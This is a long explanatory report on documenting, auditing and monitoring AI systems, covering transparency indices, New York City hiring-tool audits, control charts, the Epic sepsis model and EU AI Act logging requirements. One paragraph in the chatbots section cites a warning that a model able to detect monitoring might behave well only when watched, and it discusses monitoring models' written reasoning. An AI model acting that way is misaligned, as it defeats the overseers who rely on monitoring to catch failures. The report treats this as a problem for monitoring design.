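If the file promised only a level of accuracy, the provider's argument would be reasonable. Ferrario proposes a stricter test, under which a system remains the same only while it keeps its function, its commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on) and its measured performance against them. The provider changed the triage software's commitments, so the software fails the test unless the provider had planned those changes in advance. Taken literally, the test would also make a system "new" whenever drift lowered its performance, even if nobody had changed the code. That seems too strict a basis for a costly legal reassessment, but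 it is a sensible way to judge the file, because the recorded figures are wrong whatever caused the drop.

A series of small changes is harder to catch than one large change. Suppose forty updates each reduce the hiring tool's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A provider that compares each version only with the one before will never see a change worth reporting. If it compares the latest version's accuracy with the figure recorded in the file, it will see a fall from 94% to 86%.

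Copies of a system can also diverge. If each of the twelve institutions adjusts the triage software locally, one file has to describe twelve systems. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no criterion of its own for when two such copies count as the same system. An investigator who finds a fault at one hospital therefore can't assume that the other eleven have it, or that a good test result at one of them applies to the rest.

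Providers can reduce the problem by documenting planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such plans for medical devices, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that plans were reported for only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. For AI that US agencies use in their own decisions, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a dossier that records each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a rule for deciding when an update effectively amends the regulation the agency is applying and so requires a new legal process.

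### How complete public documents are

Documents of this type began as a voluntary practice. In 2018 researchers proposed "datasheets", which describe how a data set was collected and what it is suitable for. "Model cards" soon followed, describing a trained model's intended uses and its results for different groups. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten further formats, including system cards, audit cards and "AI nutrition facts". Model cards have no legal force, but the AI Act requires providers to write a technical file that covers much of the same ground. Only authorities and assessors can demand that file, whereas journalists can read model cards.

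Researchers can measure the quality of only the documentation that companies choose or are required to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored large AI developers on 100 indicators since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Their average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

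The fall from 58 is partly due to changes in method. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the average would be about 49. But some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. In 2025, AI21 Labs withheld figures for the computing power and energy used in training, which it had published in 2024. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

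The gaps are in areas that matter for finding faults. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Most companies publish many test results, but none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well without being good at the task, and a reader cannot tell this from the score.

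Public documents on medical AI give less information, even though a regulator has reviewed the products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the FDA's published summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023.

| Missing from the public summary | Share of 691 devices |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic make-up of the people studied | 95.5% |
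| Any assessment of bias | 91.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

The share of devices with an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onwards, but the share with safety results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported race or ethnicity.

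A missing result in a summary doesn't prove that the manufacturer skipped the test, because the FDA may hold data it hasn't published. Clinical trials are easier to check, since researchers usually enter them in public registries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports registered trials for only 34 of those 1,357 devices, and for three of the 1,059 in radiology. So for most of the devices, the summary probably mentions no trial because nobody ran one.

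AI agents have the same gap between ordinary product information and safety information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of public information on each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%) overall, and for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). They recorded these as "none found", and used "none" when they could confirm that a feature did not exist. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 agents run on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), whose makers do publish evaluations, but testing a model in conversation doesn't cover what happens when a product lets it send emails or make purchases. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments.

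### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires companies to publish evidence about their hiring tools, but in practice each employer decides whether its tool is covered. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must carry out the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use a tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

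The audit has to report an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply.

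For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, 5% is a very low rate of posted audits for tools that surveys describe as widespread.

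Nobody outside the other 373 employers can know whether they were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one have to publish an audit, depending on how each describes its own procedures. An employer with no audit online may use no tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping an audit private. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

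The researchers call this situation "null compliance." The public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Anywhere from none to all of the 373 could be in violation. If the city required every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it used no such tool, a missing document would itself be a violation.

Employers' discretion also skews the sample of published audits. Of 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the students began, but the researchers could not establish why.

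Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and the results look less favourable. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, since one audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough. Missing data was a more serious problem, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate could lie. If *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*), assuming all the unknown applicants belong to that group. With 30 applicants of unknown sex in the example above, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/130 to 70/130. Their impact ratio would then be between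 0.62 and 1.08, although the employer would report 0.8.

On this calculation, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Either way, a reader can't treat a published ratio of 0.85 as reassurance.

Enforcement did little to fill the gaps. The city's department relies on complaints, but when the state comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The published audits did contain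 visible signs of trouble, but the department, which had the power to act, missed nearly all of them. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

### The charge of paper compliance

Critics argue that documentation duties produce paperwork without improving safety, because companies learn what a satisfactory file looks like, employ people to write it, and carry on as before. Caputo describes a similar history in US administrative law, where courts demanded more and more records from agencies, which responded with "defensive documentation". For example, a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Caputo writes that reviewers may end up "merely confirming that a paper trail exists".

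New York's audits are good evidence for this charge. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had no real scores and used randomly generated ones, so the results did not reflect how the tool treats anyone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

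Defenders reply that even a cynically written statement has consequences. Under Article 99(5) of the AI Act, a provider that gives an EU authority incorrect or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, in addition to any penalty for the fault itself. Employees who might tolerate a weak product may hesitate to sign a false test report.

Liability for false statements improves documentation only when the statements are specific, because a provider can't be caught lying about a phrase as vague as "suitable candidates". Liability can also discourage companies from writing anything. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for an employer that ignores New York's law at $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish one. Liability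 therefore makes documentation more accurate where companies have no choice about filing it, but in New York it probably means that fewer companies publish any.

A recorded claim gives others a baseline to test against, which is useful whether or not the provider was honest. Suppose the hospital's recruiters read 500 randomly chosen CVs without seeing the tool's decisions, and agree with it on 430, or 86%. If the true rate were the claimed 94%, chance would typically move the result by only about one percentage point, so an eight-point gap needs another explanation. The provider might reply that nursing applicants differ from those in its test, but it would then have to disclose whom it tested. Outside researchers made a similar comparison for the sepsis model that the software company Epic sold to hospitals.

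Such a comparison is possible only if the old figure is still available. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. Many of the audits also lacked a version number, so even a reader who had saved both could not tell whether the ratios had changed because of different applicants or a different tool.

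## How does monitoring detect a system that is failing?

An accuracy figure in a technical file goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking it. The most direct check compares the system's outputs with what later happened. When outcomes are unavailable, a monitoring team needs indirect evidence, such as changes in the inputs, unusual changes in the outputs, human review of a sample, alarms from a second program, or complaints. How well each method works depends mostly on how common the fault is and how soon anyone learns the right answer.

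### Comparing outputs with outcomes

The team stores every output, matches each one to the actual outcome once it is known, and counts the errors. For a system that raises alerts, the most important measures are sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value, the share of its flags that turn out to be real.

Vendors often quote a third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on where a customer sets the alert threshold or on how rare the condition is, so a system can have a good AUROC and still overwhelm its users with false alerts.

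*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends "prequential testing", in which the team scores each prediction as soon as the outcome is known. Economic forecasters already use this method.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which results are unacceptable. *SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, includes a sample plan with quarterly reviews. Under this plan, the hospital must revalidate the model if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research that found such a plan for only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models.

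### Watching the inputs

The team can check a system's inputs immediately, without waiting for outcomes, by comparing their current make-up with that of a reference period. Teams often measure the change with the population stability index, which is the sum over all categories of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where *e* is a category's share in the reference period and *a* is its share now. If the proportion of applicants who trained abroad rises from 5% to 15%, the index is 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is serious.

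If the tool judges only 60% of foreign-trained applicants correctly, as in the earlier example, even this moderate drift would lower its overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.6% without any change to the software. In medicine, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the causes of decline include new laboratory equipment, changes in how staff code diagnoses, and events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when older models performed unpredictably.

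Input monitoring can't detect a change in which answers are correct, such as the change the hospital's new dementia unit would cause.

It would also have missed the March fault, because the fault came from a software update and the applicants were the same as before. To detect it, the team would have to monitor the years of experience that the software extracts, which is a value inside the system. Suppose 15% of applicants use a two-column layout, and the tool used to record 5% of all applicants as having no experience. After the update, that share would rise to about 19%, while the overall rejection rate would rise only from 60% to 66%. The internal value gives a much clearer signal, but only the provider may be able to see it.

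Monitoring also produces false alarms. A team that tests 100 input fields for changes every week, at the conventional 5% significance level, should expect about five alarms a week when nothing has changed. Even when the inputs have changed, many of the changes are harmless.

### Control charts

A control chart helps separate a real change from ordinary variation. If the hospital receives 250 applications a week and the tool normally rejects 60%, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or about 3.1 percentage points. The simplest chart raises an alarm when the weekly rate is more than three standard deviations from normal, in this case above 69.3% or below 50.7%. After the March update the rate averages 66%, so most weeks would not trigger an alarm.

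A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. The rule for detecting a rise is:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

Here *x*ₜ is this week's rate and *μ* is the normal rate. The allowance *k* is usually half the change the team wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The team chooses *h* to balance fast detection against false alarms. With *μ* = 60, *k* = 3 and *h* = 8, each week adds its rate minus 63, and the sum never goes below zero.

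| Week | Rejection rate (%) | Rate minus 63 | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 59 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 (update) | 65 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 67 | +4 | 6 |
| 7 | 64 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 68 | +5 | 12 (alarm) |

The one high week before the update has no lasting effect, but four moderately high weeks afterwards trigger the alarm. A monthly chart would have shown this fault at about the same time, since 66% of 1,000 applications is also outside its limits. The cumulative sum works better when a change begins mid-month, because nobody has to pick the right four weeks beforehand.

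Control charts detect changes, so they miss errors that have been constant from the start. If the tool had misread two-column CVs since its first day, its normal rate would have been 66% and the chart would not have flagged a problem.

An overall chart can also hide harm to a small group. If 50 of the 1,000 monthly applicants trained abroad, and the tool starts rejecting all of them instead of 60%, the overall rejection rate rises by only two points, well within normal variation. On a separate chart for that group, the rise from 60% to 100% is nearly six standard deviations.

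### Reading a sample

People who read a random sample of outputs can find errors that nobody thought to track. In the month after the update, the tool rejects 660 applicants, including 150 whose two-column CVs it misread. A recruiter who reads 20 of the rejected CVs, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of finding at least one that was misread. For common faults like this, spending an afternoon reading outputs may be better than any statistical method.

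Reviewing a random sample of outputs is unlikely to catch rare faults unless the sample is large. If a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one harmful output in 10,000, a review of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, reviewers need to read about 30,000, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each and may turn up only one example. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they overlook one in five, they need to read about 37,000 for the same 95% chance.

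Teams can review fewer outputs by sampling where they expect problems. If one in 200 outputs about medication is harmful, reviewing about 600 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is harmful. This works only when somebody suspects where the problem is, and the sample doesn't measure the error rate of the whole system.

### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts outputs into categories, here harmful and harmless. It can check every output, which removes the need to rely on a sample, but it produces many false alarms when harm is rare.

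Suppose a system produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss ten harmful outputs and raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At a minute per alarm, staff would need about 168 hours a day to check them, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

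The daily total of alarms doesn't help much either. If the number of harmful outputs doubled to 200, the classifier would raise about 10,180 alarms instead of 10,090. Random variation moves the total by around 100 from one day to the next, so a control chart would probably take some time to detect the change.

If the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless output in 10,000, about half its alarms would be real, but a stricter threshold usually lets more harmful outputs through. Teams therefore often run a fast classifier first, then have a person or a larger model check whatever it flags. Someone has to define the harm and collect examples of it beforehand, so a classifier is least useful for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

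### Complaints

Complaints can reveal failures that no one designed a test for. But the affected person has to notice the error, connect it with the system and know where to write, and the complaint then has to reach someone who can investigate. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people won't report problems if the process is too burdensome or if they don't know it exists. A participant in the NIST workshops expected most users, except unhappy ones, to ignore pop-up surveys.

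A low complaint rate is therefore hard to interpret. If the March fault causes 60 applicants to be wrongly refused an interview each month and one in 50 of them complains, the hospital should expect about one complaint a month, with a 30% chance of none in any given month. Complaints are also a poor guide to harm that is spread thinly over thousands of people, none of whom can see it in their own case.

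### When the right answer is late, missing or altered

A lender may wait five years to learn whether a borrower repays a five-year loan. By then it has probably replaced the model that approved the loan, so the results describe a system it no longer uses. Signs such as missed payments appear sooner, but they don't establish whether the borrower will repay the loan.

A bad tool can look excellent because the hospital never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the tool passes 400 applicants a month and rejects 600, and the hospital hires 50 of those who pass, of whom 45 do well. Ten of the rejected applicants might have done well, or 300, and the hospital's records would be the same either way. Interviewing a random handful of rejected applicants would give the hospital a second opinion on them, but it would have to hire some to see how they actually do.

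A system can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses medical models whose alerts lead doctors to prevent the predicted illness. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment, and doctors prevent 30 of those illnesses. The records then show 100 alerts and ten illnesses, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if doctors prevented more of the illnesses.

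In one simulation, the model's real accuracy stayed the same while the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points. Its apparent sensitivity fell by about 40% and its apparent positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted those figures might stop using a model that was saving lives.

Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies. A hospital could hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients, which gives a fair measurement but may deny those patients care. It could track deaths and complications instead, although these also depend on the season, on other changes in care and on whether doctors trust the alerts. Their own proposal is to estimate how much illness the alerts prevented and add it back:

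true positive predictive value = observed value − *C* / *A*

*A* is the share of patients the model flags, and *C* is the change the model caused in the overall illness rate. In the example, *C* is −0.03 (30 fewer illnesses per 1,000 patients) and *A* is 0.10, so the corrected value is 0.10 + 0.30, or 40%.

*C* is hard to find because the hospital has to know how well the treatment works for these patients, and it can't fully test the assumption that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated people. The method also covers only models that make a single prediction per patient, whereas many hospital models update their scores throughout a stay. Control charts have the same problem. In simulations that Ansari and colleagues cite, a cumulative-sum method for medical models became less effective as doctors trusted the model more.

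### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful before doctors have noticed the condition. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

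In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria similar to those of US health agencies, and counted only the scores from before sepsis began. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

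The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of them). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In most of the cases it caught, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

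Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from hospitals' billing records and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Andrew Wong, the study's lead author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model had learned to find patients whom hospitals would bill for sepsis, who are not always the patients who have it. His colleague Karandeep Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A reviewer could not have known this from the AUROC in Epic's documentation alone, and would also have needed Epic's definition of a case.

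*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same medical centre, measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. It tested the model on 77,582 hospitalisations and varied only the point at which it stopped counting the model's scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
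| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its predictions were partly based on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Some of the decline is natural, because less information is available early in a stay. Still, with an AUROC of 0.47, the model was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

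Epic replied to the 2021 study that the model helped clinicians to intervene early, and that hospital administrators could see its full formula and inputs. That September, Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both findings could be true, because a hospital that organises its staff well around the alerts may benefit from a mediocre model. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

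The model had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan results appeared. Its main weakness had been present since it was designed, so a chart of its weekly alerts would probably have looked steady throughout. The researchers found the problem because they had their own definition of sepsis, access to the scores and time to compare the two, a combination few hospitals have.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic told reporters this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model.

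*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results agreed with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests.

False alerts remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood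 count, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Alerts may also have altered the outcomes in this study, but in the opposite direction to the one Ansari and colleagues describe. The Sepsis-3 criteria count a patient as infected only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who sees an alert may order both, helping to create the case that seems to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, but they found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version went live. The definition also leaves out the most serious misses, patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

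A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used data from three Boston-area hospitals that had run the new version this way, without local tuning. When they counted only the highest score from each hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

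The usual method overstates the model's performance, partly because it ignores false alerts that come too early in patients who later develop sepsis. In a further test, Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, as many hospitals do to avoid overloading staff. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts.

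By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Regulators have acted more slowly than researchers. In May 2026 a rival company, Bayesian Health, announced what it called the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). If that is right, Epic's model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

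### Chatbots and agents

The sepsis model gives one number, which can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis. Generative systems, which produce text, code or actions, are harder to monitor because the same request can produce different outputs, several of which may be acceptable.

Because a system's outputs vary, a team needs many runs to detect a modest decline. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate on a task from 90% to 87%. With 200 runs of each version, a three-point gap could easily arise by chance. The team would need roughly 1,800 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, which is expensive when tasks are long. One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that measuring and recording uncertainty was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

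To avoid paying people to read every output, companies increasingly use a second model to grade them, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge also makes mistakes, so the team must compare a sample of its grades with those of people. If the judge marks a share *q* of all answers as wrong, catches a share *s* of the answers that really are wrong, and wrongly marks a share *f* of the good ones, the true error rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With *q* = 12% and *s* = 80%, the true rate is about 9% if *f* is 5% but under 6% if *f* is 8%, so a small mistake in checking the judge makes a large difference to the result. Updating the judge can also change the measured error rate when the system has not changed, and a judge built on the same model as the system may miss the errors that the system tends to make.

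Many of these products depend on a model that another company can change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to assess them. The practitioners' comments led to one addition, about external components and suppliers.

An agent's work may also pass through several companies' services. If an agent searches for a flight, pays for it and asks a second agent to book a hotel, each service may hold only its part of the record. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. A deployer may not know which AI systems are in use, since employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts.

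Privacy limits how closely anyone can examine chatbot conversations. People tell chatbots about their health and relationships, and enterprise customers often have contracts that restrict who may read their data. Anthropic's Clio addresses this by having a model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, because Clio hides groups small enough to identify someone, and a new and rare failure may appear only in a small group. They also caution that Clio can't establish what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

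Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues warn that a model that can detect tests may also detect monitoring, and behave well only when it does. One response is to monitor the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Early results are promising, but developers may have to accept slower or slightly weaker models to keep that reasoning informative, a trade-off the researchers call a "monitorability tax". A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no access to the model's reasoning or outputs.

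### What stops organisations from monitoring well

Rao and colleagues report that one NIST workshop drew 33 people from federal agencies, another drew 26 outside experts and the largest drew 157 people. The evidence comes from remarks in the organisers' notes and passages in published papers, so it shows which barriers practitioners meet but not how common each is.

Participants repeatedly said that they lacked agreed methods. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline before release, and how far a system should depart from it before somebody acts. A team needs both numbers to set up the cumulative-sum chart. Measures that suit one use often don't suit another, which makes it hard to build a standard tool.

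Participants often raised money and incentives. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and one participant said that companies had no reason to build it unless customers would pay for the extra feature. Competition also encourages companies to release quickly. Organisations struggle to hire people who can choose sensible measures, and internal rules can slow the work. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies involving people, even when those studies were exempt from full ethical review.

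Participants also worried about measuring the wrong thing. They mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get, and Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it. For example, the hospital's provider could easily chart how quickly the tool processes CVs, but would learn nothing from this about the nurses it rejects. Rao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in research. Published papers focused more on security, while workshop participants more often discussed how people use and respond to AI systems.

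Finally, some participants did not know what their organisation planned to do when monitoring found an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it. When the alarm on the hospital's chart goes off in week 8, somebody must have the time to review the rejected CVs and the authority to suspend the tool while the provider investigates.

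## What must a log contain, and when can it be trusted?

Once an alarm or complaint raises suspicion, an investigator has to reconstruct individual decisions. For each one, they need to know which version of the system ran, what input it received, what output it gave, what the responsible person did with that output and what happened afterwards.

Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and in January 2028 it refuses a warehouse worker who earns €725 a week. The log entry for her application might look like this:

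| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Application and time | No. 48213, 14 January 2028, 10:42:07 |
| System version | 3.2 |
| Input | Stored copy of the application form |
| Output | Score 541; the system recommends refusal below 560 |
| Human action | Employee 117 confirmed the refusal at 10:42:19 |
| What followed | Refusal letter on 15 January; complaint on 2 February |

The bank later discovers that version 3.2 mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay, so it treated this applicant as if she earned less than a quarter of her real income. Version 3.1 read pay correctly. Both versions were in use on 14 January because the bank was updating one branch at a time. From the entry above, an investigator can tell that the faulty version assessed her. Without the version number, the investigator couldn't rule out that version 3.1 had assessed her correctly and refused her, because every other field would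 be the same. The bank would also have to reopen every refusal of a weekly-paid applicant from that period.

The investigator could rerun her application through both versions. If 3.1 gives 603 and 3.2 gives 541, the logged score shows which one the bank used. But this works only if somebody kept both versions and each gives the same score every time, and systems built on generative models often give different scores for the same application.

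*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the AI Act, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. The software checks separately for a link to the system's version, so the bank's investigator could have a log with all six fields and still not know which version produced the output. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. The Commission has asked standards bodies to supply the detail, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the request refers them back to the elements in Article 12, the Act's own general text.

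One version number may not be enough if the bank's system relies on another company's model, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered. Both fields are optional, though, so a valid log could omit them.

### Can a log show that a person was in control?

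Employee 117 confirmed the refusal 12 seconds after the system recommended it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the person overseeing the system must be able to override it, not just be present.

The same log entry, a confirmation at 10:42:19, could come from two very different banks. At one, the employee had studied the application that morning and could have approved the loan with a click. At the other, overruling the system required a manager's signature and a two-day wait, and staff had to clear 200 files per shift.

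Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a general argument. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure, applied to the record, would always return the true answer. No such procedure exists if the same record is consistent with both answers. Janssen concludes that a basic log of actions, times and permissions is not enough. The record must also classify events in legally relevant terms (for example, that a file contained protected personal data) and include the relationship on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or who had authority at that moment.

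| Question | What a basic log contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The system sent a file | Whether the file was protected and the recipient external |
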